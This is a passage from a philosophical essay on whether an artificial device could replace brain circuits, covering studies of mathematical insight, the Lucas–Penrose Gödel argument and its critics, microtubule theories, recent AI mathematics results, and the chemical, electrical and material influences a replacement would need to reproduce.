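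The experiment tested judgement rather than discovery. Four seconds is enough to recall a theorem or spot an obvious counterexample, but the volunteers were not struggling with a problem and suddenly seeing the answer. Tabatabaeian, O’bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights*, studied something closer to discovery. They filmed six mathematicians with doctorates, each working alone at a blackboard on two problems from a very hard undergraduate competition. In just over four hours of film, the mathematicians exclaimed something like "aha" or "oh, I see" 24 times.

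One researcher recorded every occasion on which a mathematician's attention moved from one thing on the board to another, for example from an equation to a diagram. The researchers then measured how unpredictable each move was, given the moves of the previous minute. If *P* is the probability of a move, estimated from those recent moves, its *surprisal* is

*h* = −log₂ *P*.

A move that is certain has a surprisal of 0, and one that happens half the time has a surprisal of 1. One mathematician kept looking from a line she had drawn to a list of numbers beside it. About thirty seconds before an insight, she turned from the line to a triangle on the other side of the board, a move with a probability of 0.11.

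On average, moves became less predictable from more than two minutes before an insight. Mean surprisal was 1.23 just before an insight and 1.07 when no insight was near. The difference is small, roughly that between a move with a probability of 43% and one with a probability of 48%, and it comes from a small number of insights. But it suggests that an insight that feels instantaneous may be the end of a longer process, part of which takes place at the blackboard. The mathematician's device would have to take part in this work at the blackboard with his hands and eyes.

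Tabatabaeian and colleagues also used an equation to illustrate how gradual change can produce a sudden insight. Let *U* stand for understanding, from 0 (complete misconception) to 1 (perfect understanding), and let

d*U*/d*t* = γ(1 − *U*)² / (0.1² + (1 − *U*)²) − *U*(1 − *U*).

The first term represents the drive to try something new, with strength γ, and the second represents the pull of one's original idea. This pull is strongest when *U* is ½. As γ slowly rises, *U* stays low until γ passes about 0.26. Beyond that point the pull is never strong enough to stop *U*, which rises rapidly towards 1. The equation is far too simple to model a mathematician realistically, but a computer can easily solve it. The suddenness of insight is therefore no reason to think that insight can't be computed.

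### Insights that are wrong

People can have a strong feeling of insight about a wrong answer, as Danek and Wiley found with their magic tricks. If an insight were a direct perception of truth, the feeling would presumably come only with true ideas. Researchers can also deliberately cause feelings of insight about wrong answers. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, participants first saw material that made them think of certain words, and then solved anagrams that looked like those words but were scrambled versions of others. Many had an aha moment on reaching the wrong word.

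An aha moment can even make an unrelated claim seem truer. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) showed 3,000 people general claims such as "people's core qualities are fixed" and gave them an anagram to solve at the same time. People rated a claim as truer when they solved the anagram with an aha moment. In a second experiment with 1,564 people, this happened only when the aha moment coincided with the claim. Solving an anagram provides no evidence about human nature, so the participants seem to have misjudged where their conviction came from.

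Even so, a feeling of insight is some evidence that a solution is right. *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight* reviews experiments with word puzzles, anagrams, picture puzzles and magic tricks in which solutions that came with insight tended to be more accurate than those that didn't. The false insights in the priming experiments also felt weaker than true ones. But the feeling can be wrong, so a mathematician who claims to see that something is true may need to give a reason as well.

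### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that a theorem of logic proves that minds are not machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The argument concerns *formal systems*, which have fixed axioms and rules of inference. A computer can check whether any supposed proof follows the rules. A formal system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. If a computer prints mathematical statements forever, some formal system proves those same statements, so a limit on formal systems is also a limit on computers.

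In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system *F* that includes enough arithmetic, a sentence *G*(*F*) that is true exactly when *F* does not prove it. Lucas and Penrose reason roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a consistent formal system *F* captures everything a mathematician can establish.
2. If *F* proved *G*(*F*), then *G*(*F*) would be false. *F* would also be able to prove that it had proved it, and so would prove the negation of *G*(*F*) too. Since *F* is consistent, it doesn't prove *G*(*F*).
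3. *G*(*F*) is true exactly when *F* doesn't prove it, so *G*(*F*) is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that *G*(*F*) is true.
5. So the mathematician can establish something that *F* can't, and *F* does not capture everything he can establish. The same goes for any other formal system.

The weak point is the fourth step. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, notes that *F* can itself prove the conditional statement "if *F* is consistent, then *G*(*F*) is true". The mathematician does better than *F* only if he can also establish that *F* is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if the mathematician's reasoning is such a system *F*, we should expect that he can't establish that *F* is consistent either. A system that captured his reasoning might be as complicated as his brain, and there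 is no reason to think he could inspect it and see that it will never lead to a contradiction.

Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system as a foundation for arithmetic, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. Frege's axioms had presumably seemed clearly true to him.

Penrose accepts that mathematicians make mistakes. In a reply to nine critics, he says that his argument concerns what mathematicians can establish in principle once they have corrected their errors (Penrose, 1996). He finds it hard to believe that this ideal competence is an algorithm too complicated for anyone to recognise as sound, since mathematicians take themselves to be following reasons they understand. He also argues that natural selection is unlikely to have given our ancestors an algorithm that copes with sophisticated questions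 about infinite sets, because such questions made no difference to their survival. He thinks it more plausible that evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding.

This shows at most that an unrecognisable algorithm would be surprising. Evolution might also have favoured a general computational capacity that we can't analyse in detail, and it might have turned out to work for infinite sets. Chalmers points out that a program simulating a whole brain wouldn't look like a list of axioms and rules. One could construct an equivalent list, but its rules might be as complicated as the program. A person can reason with a reliable procedure without being able to prove that it is reliable.

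Gödel concluded, more cautiously, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. Penrose reports that Gödel could not rule out a machine that was equivalent to human mathematical intuition but that nobody could prove to be sound. Penrose grants that such a machine is logically possible.

### Whether we can trust our own reasoning

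Penrose has a second argument, which does not require the mathematician to inspect *F* at all. It needs only a conclusion about what would follow if he were *F*, where "I am *F*" is short for "*F* captures all the methods of proof open to me":

1. Suppose that I am *F*.
2. My methods of proof are sound, which means that they lead only to truths. So *F* is sound, and so is *F*′, the system *F* with the added statement "I am *F*".
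3. So the Gödel sentence of the larger system, *G*(*F*′), is true, and *F*′ can't prove it.
4. But I have just derived *G*(*F*′) from the supposition that I am *F*. Since *F*′ has all my methods plus that supposition, it can derive *G*(*F*′) as well.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not *F*.

Chalmers considers this much better than the first argument, and thinks that the trouble lies in the assumption that we know for certain that our own reasoning is sound. Following a suggestion from the computer scientist Daryl McCullough, he shows that this assumption leads to a contradiction even for a reasoner who isn't a computer. Let *B*(*A*) mean "I believe *A* with complete certainty", and construct a sentence *G* such that

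*G* if and only if not *B*(*G*).

Now suppose that I am certain of my own consistency and can reason about my beliefs. If I believed *G*, I would believe that I believed it. But *G* implies that I don't believe it, so I would also believe that I didn't. My beliefs would then be contradictory. I am certain that they aren't, so I conclude that I don't believe *G*. *G* is true exactly when I don't believe it, so I have proved *G*, and now I believe it. I have contradicted myself, and nothing in the reasoning assumed that I am a formal system. Chalmers concludes that Penrose has blamed the wrong assumption. Perhaps our reasoning is sound, but we can't be completely certain that it is.

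Penrose replies that this conclusion is far too drastic, because the contradiction arises only if the reasoner may hold beliefs about any subject. He restricts his argument to statements that a particular computation never halts. "There is no odd perfect number" is an example, because it means that a computer searching for one would never stop. He then imagines a reasoner that asserts all the true statements of this type and no false ones. This reasoner can privately trust itself without contradiction, because the sentence *G* that causes the problem is not a statement about a computation and the reasoner never has to judge it.

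The reply shows that trusting oneself isn't always incoherent. But Penrose's imaginary reasoner is not a computer, and the dispute is about computers. The statement "*F* is consistent" means that a search for a contradiction in *F* would never end, so it belongs to the restricted class. A reasoner that was *F* could trust its own reasoning as long as it didn't know which system it was. If it learned that it was *F*, it could no longer be completely certain of both that fact and its own soundness.

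That position doesn't seem absurd. If neuroscientists gave the mathematician a complete description of his reasoning as a program, he could reasonably become a little less sure that he would never accept a falsehood. The philosopher Peter Koellner examined the second argument in detail in 2018, using a formal theory of truth and provability. One can prove Gödel's either-or conclusion in this theory, but Penrose's argument for the superiority of the mind fails. Most logicians and philosophers have found both versions unpersuasive.

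### What would follow for the device

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose holds that a computer could not properly simulate everything a brain does. He distinguishes this from the view, close to Searle's, that a computer could do so but would not be aware as a result. If he is right, the computation premise fails, because a device running a program would sooner or later send different signals from the brain's, and the mathematician's colleagues should eventually notice that something is wrong.

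The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that nobody could ever observe such a failure. A person produces only a finite amount of speech and writing in a lifetime, and some program could produce exactly the same output, if only by storing it in advance. Penrose answers that the store would have to cover every question anyone might ask, and every follow-up, so it would be exponentially larger than the person's actual output. Whoever filled it would also need to understand the mathematics to put in correct answers. This is a good reply to the idea of building the device from stored answers, but the device only has to match one mortal and fallible mathematician, while Penrose's argument concerns an ideal mathematician with unlimited time. Even if no program could match the ideal one, Penrose would need a further argument to show that none could match the man in the example.

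Penrose's conclusion would also not refute the other premises. The region might still affect the rest of the brain only through electrical and chemical signals, and a device that used the same uncomputable physics might still produce those signals. Chalmers has remarked that uncomputable neurons would not undermine his principle about experience, which concerns functional organisation rather than computation.

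### Microtubules

If mathematicians do something uncomputable, the physics of their brains must allow it. Known physical laws seem to be computable, at least to any accuracy one chooses, so Penrose looked for new physics in the gap between quantum theory and gravity. In quantum theory, a particle can be in a *superposition* of two places at once, although we only ever find it in one. Penrose proposed that gravity makes a superposition collapse into one of the alternatives, after a time of roughly

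τ = ħ / *E*,

where ħ is a constant of quantum theory and *E* is a measure of the gravitational difference between the alternatives. The more mass that is in two places at once, the sooner it collapses. He conjectured that which alternative results is neither random nor computable.

The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested where in the brain this might happen. Neurons, like other cells, contain *microtubules*, hollow protein tubes that give the cell its shape and serve as tracks for transporting material. In the 1990s, the two of them developed a theory called orchestrated objective reduction. According to this theory, the proteins in many microtubules enter a joint superposition, and each collapse is a moment of experience that also influences when neurons fire.

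The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland attacked both the logic and the biology of the proposal in 1995, and Penrose and Hameroff called their arguments highly misleading and partly incorrect. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that disturbances from the warm, wet surroundings of a microtubule would destroy a superposition in it within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, some ten billion times shorter than a spike. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated a time of up to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still shorter than a spike.

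In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported a search, in a laboratory under an Italian mountain, for the radiation that the simplest model of gravitational collapse predicts. They found too little radiation and ruled that model out, but Penrose's own version doesn't clearly predict it. In 2024 Sahil Khan and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and then an anaesthetic gas. The treated rats took about 69 seconds longer than usual to lose consciousness, measured by whether they could turn themselves upright. This suggests that microtubules play some part in how the anaesthetic works. But microtubules do many ordinary jobs in neurons, and neither experiment detected a quantum computation in a living brain, let alone an uncomputable process. The theory is still speculative and has little direct support.

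Even if the physics were right, the theory's link with experience would need a separate defence. Chalmers asks why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to experience any more than computations should. An uncomputable process might explain how a mathematician reaches a conclusion that no program could reach, but it would leave open why the mathematician experiences anything in reaching it.

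### What computers can now prove

Computers have recently become much better at mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The Next Web (October 2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, reports OpenAI's warning that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so those with them are the safest evidence. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and then solved the last one that no AI had solved. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%, on an earlier version of the set.

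These results are evidence about performance. A correct proof shows that a system found a result, and success on a wide range of unfamiliar problems is some evidence of understanding, meaning the ability to apply an idea to new cases. But a Lean proof looks the same whether or not the system experienced anything while finding it. Poincaré's experience shows that even in people, the feeling of insight and a proof can each occur without the other.

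The results don't by themselves refute Penrose either. Every theorem that Lean checks follows from axioms people chose, so a computer could in principle have found it by trying every possible proof. Penrose never denied that. He claims that no single program could capture everything mathematicians can in principle come to know, and no finite list of theorems could disprove that. He could add that these systems learned from a vast amount of human mathematics, so people supplied the understanding, as he thought Maudlin's programmer would have to.

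But Penrose also predicted that sensitive enough questioning would usually reveal a computer's lack of genuine understanding, and did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could hold an easy, intelligent conversation about mathematics. This prediction looks much less plausible than it did in 1996. If programs can solve problems that most professional mathematicians cannot, it is harder to say which of the mathematician's abilities the device would fail to reproduce.

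## What passes between a brain region and the rest of the brain and body

To replace the woman's circuits, the surgeon has to know every way they affect the surrounding tissue. The boundary premise is that they affect it only through electrical signals and chemical concentrations. But brain cells also have weight, warmth and shape, and they contain thousands of kinds of protein. The surgeon would have to find out which of these properties neighbouring cells respond to.

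### Hanson and Lee on what a copy can leave out

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that a copy of a brain can leave out nearly all of its physical detail. A signal processor is a system whose job is to maintain some relation between its inputs and its outputs, as a hearing aid does between incoming and outgoing sound. Any such system has far more physical properties than signals, and it would work badly if something like the exact temperature of its casing could easily disturb those signals. So engineers keep the signals separate from everything else, and Hanson expects that natural selection did much the same in brains. Copying a brain would then require only the quantities that carry signals, which he calls signal dimensions, and the rule by which each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. He allows that a processor may sometimes use physical noise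 as a source of randomness, but then almost any noise will do.

Hanson was replying to the writer Timothy B. Lee, whose objection he quotes. Lee argued that one computer can imitate another perfectly because the second computer's designers specified which details matter. A brain has no designers, he said, so anyone modeling it must guess which details to keep and will get some wrong. Lee compared the result to a weather simulation, which can predict large-scale trends for a limited time but not where each raindrop will fall. He thought small errors about single neurons would likewise grow into large errors about the whole brain.

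Hanson replies that the weather doesn't process signals. Selection has favoured brains that keep working despite small disturbances, but it hasn't made storms robust in this way. He points out that people function nearly as well as usual after a blow to the side of the head, and reasonably well on drugs that interfere with their neurotransmitters. He adds that 200,000 people by then had artificial ears, which work without simulating the tissue of a natural ear.

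In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee calls the ears a poor example. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, so they could build an artificial ear from a description of its purpose. Nobody has a description like that for most brain circuits. Lee thinks computers are the special case, because people designed them to be easy to reason about, whereas a brain resembles many other natural systems that computers simulate badly. His example is protein folding, where biologists knew the components and the rules but still couldn't predict the final shape. That example is now out of date, because neural networks can predict the structure of almost any known protein with high accuracy, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* notes. They learned this largely from known structures, without following each atom as the protein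 folds, so a good shortcut can exist even where a full simulation isn't feasible.

The weather comparison also fails to distinguish prediction from imitation. A weather model that puts Tuesday's rain in the wrong valley has made a wrong forecast, but it may still produce a realistic October. As Turing's reply about continuous machines suggests, the device only has to send signals that the region could just as well have sent. Errors that always go in the same direction are more worrying. If the device released slightly too little dopamine every day, the woman's moods might change even though each release was within the normal range.

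Hanson's evidence also suits his own purpose better than it suits the surgeon's. He wanted copies that could replace human workers in most of the economy, and he says copies equivalent to brains on mild drugs would be good enough. A woman on a mild drug may be able to do her accounts but feel quite differently about her husband. Drugs can change people's feelings while leaving them able to work, which is a reason to think love depends on details an employer could ignore.

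His principle also doesn't specify which quantities evolution has turned into signals, so we can only find out what crosses a region's edge by observation. *Is the mind a program* compares natural selection to a hurried programmer who adds each feature with the smallest change that works, until the whole program is tangled. Suppose busy cells leak a waste product. The amount of waste carries information about how busy the cells are. An animal whose neighbouring cells happen to respond to it may do slightly better, and after enough generations the leak becomes a signal.

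### Chemicals that spread

*Neuromodulators* are the slower chemical signals, such as dopamine and norepinephrine (also called noradrenaline), that spread beyond a single gap to reach many cells. Some, including oxytocin, are *neuropeptides*, which are short chains of the same building blocks as proteins. A neuromodulator's effect can depend on where a neuron releases it as well as how much. Quanta Magazine describes studies in which molecules from different branches of the same neuron influenced whether a mouse ran or stopped.

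*Hormones* reach the brain through the blood. Under stress, the adrenal glands above the kidneys release cortisol, which enters cells, binds to receptors inside them and changes which genes are active. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao cites research on how adrenal stress hormones enhance memory for emotionally arousing experiences. So if the woman remembers her wedding vividly, these hormones may be part of the reason. The brain also controls many of the glands and releases some hormones into the blood itself. If the region included cells that release hormones, the device would have to release them too.

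*Nitric oxide* is a gas that dissolves in the brain's fluids. Cells make it when they need it, and it passes straight through their membranes, so it can affect nearby cells that have no synapse with the cell that released it. Cao cites a 2008 study by Joern Steinert and colleagues, which found that at one type of synapse, nitric oxide regulates how excitable the receiving neuron is. She also cites work by John Garthwaite and colleagues on blood vessels that use the gas to signal to nerve fibres, a case where the sender isn't a brain cell.

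A concentration can be a signal because receptors respond to how much of a chemical surrounds them, whatever its source. In the simplest case, if *C* is the concentration and *K* is the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied, the occupied fraction is

*C* / (*C* + *K*).

When the concentration *C* equals the dissociation constant *K*, half the receptors are occupied, and when *C* is three times *K*, three quarters are. A molecule released by a device affects occupancy exactly as much as one released by a cell, but enough molecules must arrive in time.

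Molecules spread by wandering at random. If *D* is the diffusion constant, which measures how quickly a molecule wanders in a particular medium, the typical time to travel a distance *x* in one direction is about

*t* = *x*² / (2*D*).

Because travel time grows with the square of the distance, a molecule takes a hundred times as long to travel 100 micrometres, roughly the thickness of a human hair, as it takes to travel 10, whatever the value of *D*. If the shorter trip takes a tenth of a second, the longer one takes ten seconds. Suppose a living cell used to supply a modulator from 10 micrometres away, and the device's nearest outlet is 100 micrometres away. The signal would arrive far too late, and it would be weaker because the molecules would have spread out and other cells would have absorbed some of them on the way.

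The device would therefore need a great many outlets close to its edge. But slow diffusion also makes the task easier, because chemicals from deep inside the region reach the edge late, with their rapid changes in concentration smoothed out. The device only has to reproduce the smoothed concentrations that would have reached the edge.

The right amount of a chemical to release also depends on how much space there is between the cells. According to *Dysregulation of Astrocytic ATP/Adenosine Release in the Hippocampus*, cells wrapped around the synapses control the volume of this space, which affects both concentrations and diffusion. If the space halves, the same number of molecules produces twice the concentration.

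### Cells that pass messages to neurons

*Astrocytes* are star-shaped cells that wrap around the synapses. They feed neurons and clear away used transmitter, and biologists long regarded them mainly as support for neurons. They don't fire spikes, but they have receptors for many of the chemicals that neurons detect, and they release chemicals of their own.

When something in the environment demands attention, a small group of cells in the brainstem releases norepinephrine across much of the brain. Neuroscientists had mostly assumed that norepinephrine changes synapses by acting on neurons. Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, tested this assumption by deleting norepinephrine receptors from astrocytes alone. Synapses then stopped responding to norepinephrine, although the neurons still had their receptors. Three other ways of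 silencing astrocytes had the same result. In an intact brain, norepinephrine acts on the astrocyte, and ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, then reaches the synapse. The ATP breaks down into adenosine, which weakens the synapse by binding to receptors on its sending side.

The final version appeared in *Science* in May 2025 with two other studies that also found modulators acting on neurons through astrocytes. In fruit flies, astrocytes don't respond to dopamine without an alerting signal from a chemical called tyramine, as Science News' *‘Silent’ cells play a surprising role in how brains work* explains. The third study found that astrocytes in young zebrafish help the fish give up when swimming doesn't move them forward. The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior* lists a fourth study from the same two months.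 These experiments used mice, fish and flies, and none was about affection or mathematics. But the effect appeared in very different species, so it would be surprising if human brains lacked it.

The surgeon has to account for this. Suppose the device reproduced every spike and all the transmitter that the region's neurons would have sent, but none of the ATP from its astrocytes. When something caught the woman's attention, synapses just outside the region would be stronger than they should be, and the rest of her brain would soon send the device different signals. A complete map of the connections between neurons wouldn't help either. Marc Freeman, who led the fly study, told Quanta Magazine in *Once thought to support neurons, astrocytes turn out to be in charge* (2026) that neurons can change their firing dramatically without any change in their connections.

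These findings count against a boundary premise that mentions only neurons, but not against one that mentions chemical concentrations, because the astrocytes in these experiments affected neurons by changing the concentration of adenosine or other chemicals. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two criticisms of the *neuron doctrine*, the view that spikes are the only brain activity needed to explain the mind. The more modest criticism is that a copy must include continuous quantities as well as all-or-nothing spikes. The more radical one is that some of the brain's physical organisation isn't computational. The astrocyte studies clearly support the modest criticism, but they don't establish the radical one, because an astrocyte that responds to norepinephrine by raising adenosine levels could still be following a rule that a computer can calculate.

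### Electric fields

When many neurons are active together, currents flow through the fluid around them and create an electric field, which slightly changes the voltage of nearby neurons. This effect is usually hard to distinguish from signaling through synapses, because neurons that are close together tend to be connected by synapses as well.

Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, cut slices of visual cortex completely in half and left the halves pressed together. The slices produced a slow rhythm like that of deep sleep, with bursts of activity every few seconds. The researchers triggered bursts in one half with tiny puffs of the transmitter glutamate, and recorded a wave about 4% as large in the other. A wave still crossed when they put a sheet of Teflon between the halves, so a chemical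 seeping through the cut couldn't have carried it.

They then changed how often they triggered bursts in one half. In 10 of 16 slices, the rhythm of the other half shifted in the same direction, typically after about 17 seconds. When they turned one half upside down, the field still crossed the cut, but the rhythm no longer followed. This fits an electrical explanation. The main neurons in the cortex stand roughly parallel, each like a tiny battery, so a field would affect their voltage differently in an upside-down half. However, the upside-down test involved only three slices. Neurons also act most in unison during deep sleep, so the fields probably have less influence when the woman is awake and watching her husband load the washing machine.

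Other evidence suggests that small fields can matter outside deep sleep. *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* describes recordings in which fields changed the voltage of cortical neurons by less than half a millivolt but still affected their spikes, especially when the field varied slowly. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, seems to have evolved to use this effect. According to *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons*, basket cells can briefly inhibit large neurons called Purkinje cells by changing the voltage outside them. A cap-like structure around the contact between the cells confines the current and makes the Purkinje cell more sensitive to it.

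So the device can't send all its electrical signals down individual fibres. It would also have to create the right field in the surrounding tissue, perhaps with electrodes all over its surface. At the slow frequencies of brain activity, the voltages over a region's whole surface, together with the currents outside, determine the field everywhere outside it, so the currents inside the device can be completely different from those in the original region. *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* reports that neural circuits respond to fields of little more than 0.1 volts per metre, which gives a rough idea of how accurate the electrodes would have to be. Some theories identify experience with the brain's electromagnetic field, but such theories would be a reason to doubt the experience premise, not the boundary premise.

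### Blood, heat and growth

Active brain tissue adjusts its own blood supply to get the oxygen and glucose it needs. Astrocytes press their "endfeet" against small blood vessels. *Modulation of the Neurovascular Unit by the Locus Coeruleus–Norepinephrine System* describes how norepinephrine can raise calcium in an endfoot, which leads the astrocyte to release a substance that narrows the vessel. A 1998 study by Leonid Krimer and colleagues found that dopamine also regulates small vessels in the cortex.

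Blood flow may in turn affect how neurons process information. Cao and the neuroscientist Christopher Moore proposed this in 2008 as the "hemo-neural hypothesis". The idea is less well established than neurons' effect on blood flow, but it could matter here because the vessels that supply the region also supply its neighbours. If a device with its own battery took no oxygen and sent no signals to the vessels, the cells next to it might get too much blood or too little.

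Much of blood's effect on a neuron depends on the concentrations of substances around it, such as oxygen, glucose and cortisol. Blood also presses on the vessel walls and carries heat away. The whole brain uses about 20 watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If a surgeon replaced half of it with a device that gave off almost no heat, the woman's brain would produce about 10 watts less heat, and neurons work more slowly when they are cooler.

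Neurons can also grow new branches and form new synapses, including across the boundary the surgeon chose. Over ten years of marriage, the woman's original circuits might have connected to cells they didn't touch on the day of the operation. Chemicals guide the growth of a new connection and signals later pass through it, but the connection itself is neither an electrical signal nor a chemical concentration.

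| What affects the surroundings | Does the boundary premise cover it? | What the device would need |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromodulators, peptides and hormones | Yes, as concentrations | Outlets and sensors close to the cells and vessels involved |
| Nitric oxide | Yes, as a concentration | A way to make the gas when needed |
| Astrocyte signals | Yes, as concentrations | Supplies of ATP, adenosine and other chemicals |
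| Electric fields | Yes, if "electrical signals" includes fields | Electrodes across the surface |
| Blood flow | Partly, through the oxygen, glucose and hormones it carries | Control of nearby vessels |
| Heat, pressure and swelling | No | A heater or cooler, and a casing that can change shape |
| Growth of new connections | No | Contacts that can form and disappear |

Strictly speaking, the boundary premise is false, because the woman's circuits warm their neighbours, press on them and grow into them. A defender can replace the premise with a broader one, that the region affects everything else only through physical influences at its edge and that a device could produce all of them. The conclusion about behaviour still follows, because *O* in the earlier equation can stand for any influence that crosses the edge. Hanson accepts this sort of revision. He says that nobody knows how many signal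 dimensions a brain has, and that emulation gets harder as the number rises. Heat adds little difficulty, since engineers already know how to keep an object at 37 degrees.

But the revised premise contains two claims, one about brains and one about devices. Few people would deny the first, that the region affects its surroundings only through influences that cross its edge. The second, that something other than living tissue could produce all those influences together, is much less obvious.

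### Cao's argument that function restricts material

Cao (2022) argues that reproducing what a brain state does in a different material may be much harder than philosophers have assumed. She questions *multiple realizability*, the thesis that systems with very different physical constitutions can have the same kind of mental state. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that psychological states are multiply realized in different creatures. Cao accepts that what matters about a brain state is what it does, but argues that doing all of it may require something very like a brain. Her argument doesn't rely on flesh having a special power to produce feeling.

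She argues that a substitute for part of the brain has to affect everything else as the original did. Because of how the brain evolved, the same molecules and processes often both keep cells alive and carry signals, so a substitute can't take over only the signalling. It has to do several jobs at once, at the right speed, and few materials may be able to do that.

ATP and lactate both feed neurons and signal to them, and one can't say where the feeding stops and the signalling begins. Neurons need ATP for energy, but it also breaks down into adenosine, which Lefton and colleagues found weakens synapses. *Tuning and Fine-Tuning of Synapses with Adenosine* notes that almost all cells release ATP or adenosine. Astrocytes produce lactate as fuel for neurons, and *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* describes how norepinephrine prompts astrocytes to release more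 of it while an animal forms a memory.

Cao also uses the colour of brains to show how a property can accompany a brain's function without contributing to it. A brain's greyish pink plays no part in what it does. But probably no set of materials both looks green and has exactly the functional properties of a brain, so the laws of nature may rule out a green duplicate. They might rule out a silicon one in the same way, even if nothing about experience depends on carbon as such.

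This argument is compatible with the experience premise. Cao says she is disputing only whether very different materials could have the same functional organisation, not whether that organisation would bring the same experience. If Cao is right about the woman's circuits, the surgeon's device will fail in a way that other people could in principle observe. The woman might become forgetful, or stop worrying when her husband is late.

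### What only has to be right at the edge

For the surgeon's purposes, the device needs real adenosine only where living cells will detect it. Inside the region, the device's parts can communicate digitally, like Chalmers's neighbouring chips, so it can store the adenosine concentration as a number and update it. Similarly, Quanta Magazine reports that the computational neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy thinks brain-inspired computing doesn't need chemistry, because algorithms can include equivalents of the molecules.

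So Cao's argument is strongest against replacing a single neuron, because all of a neuron lies close to its boundary with the surrounding tissue. In a compact region, the share of the chemistry that takes place near the boundary shrinks as the region gets larger. If a cube of tissue becomes twice as wide, its surface is four times as large but its volume is eight times as large. The circuits for love, however, are probably spread out and mixed up with circuits for other things. Their boundary would run through a great deal of living tissue, and the device would have to deliver adenosine almost everywhere. The surgeon could reduce the problem by replacing the neighbouring tissue as well, but then the device would also have to do whatever that tissue did.

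A limit on which materials can support experience could also still allow some artificial ones. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the brain at a series of levels, each of which leaves out some detail from the level below. If experience needs a particular chemical or electrical process, the description at the relevant level must include that process but can still omit other details. This narrows the range of possible substitutes but leaves more than one. For example, a device that combined silicon with pumps, electrodes and a few cultured cells might be a suitable substitute even if silicon alone wouldn't be.

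This reply could make the principle untestable, because any failure of the device could be blamed on an incomplete list. The list may also keep growing until the device includes living astrocytes, a blood supply and fibres that grow. Such a device would be poor evidence that feeling doesn't need living tissue. The principle is interesting only if a device can produce the influences on the list without becoming a piece of brain.

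Cao also worries about looking only at the edge. She cites *Reductionism and its heuristics* (2006), in which Wimsatt criticises what he calls *interface determinism*, the assumption that all that matters in analysing a system is "what comes or goes across the system-environment interface". The assumption is fairly safe when the question is what the system does to its surroundings at a given moment, because a cause inside the region can't affect the rest of the brain without crossing the edge somehow. It is riskier over longer periods, because the region's inner state determines how it will respond later. A device that matched the region's signals for a week might still have stored the wrong memories. Cao therefore suggests counting a unit's changes to itself as part of its output. For the surgeon, this means that the device must respond correctly to whatever might happen to the woman later,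 not just to the signals researchers recorded before the operation.

Interface determinism is an assumption about both a system's behaviour and its nature. Someone who rejects it for that reason may accept the experience premise only for an emulation.

A device that needs no chemistry inside must still calculate what the missing chemistry would have done. Cao doubts that this is feasible, because simulating the interaction of just two proteins for less than a thousandth of a second already takes an enormous amount of computing. She is more hopeful about narrow abilities in controlled conditions, where fewer of the brain's properties matter and artificial networks have had striking success. Love, such as a woman feels when her husband comes home, isn't a narrow ability and doesn't occur in controlled conditions. But the device may not have to follow individual proteins, just as a program can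 predict a protein's shape without following every atom as it folds.

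## Whether a device could compute and deliver the same signals

Engineers have connected artificial neurons to living circuits and have tested a device in patients that computes some of the signals one brain area sends to another. Nobody has yet replaced the larger circuits behind a person's love or mathematical insight, and Penrose would deny that a computer could produce the signals behind everything a mathematician does.

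### Sensing, computing and delivering

A replacement device has to sense the spikes, chemicals and fields that arrive at its edge, compute the signals that the brain region it replaces would have sent back, and deliver those signals by passing current or releasing chemicals at the right place and time.

Suppose the region sends spikes out along a million fibres, about as many as there are in the nerve from one eye. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so the device has to work out a thousand times a second whether each fibre should fire. That makes

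1,000,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000,000

on-or-off values a second, before any chemistry. An ordinary office network cable can carry that much. The device could also manage with less, because neurons are silent most of the time. If each fibre fires five times a second on average, the device sends five million spikes a second, and 20 binary digits are enough to identify the fibre for each one. The total is then about 100 million digits a second.

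Delivering each spike to the right fibre is much harder than computing the signals. Most implants in people's brains have at most a few thousand contacts, and a pulse from one contact usually excites many cells around it. Devices that release chemicals are at an even earlier stage. In 2015 Daniel Simon and colleagues in Sweden described an artificial neuron, far larger than a real one, that detected a transmitter in one dish and responded by releasing acetylcholine in another, where living cells reacted to it.

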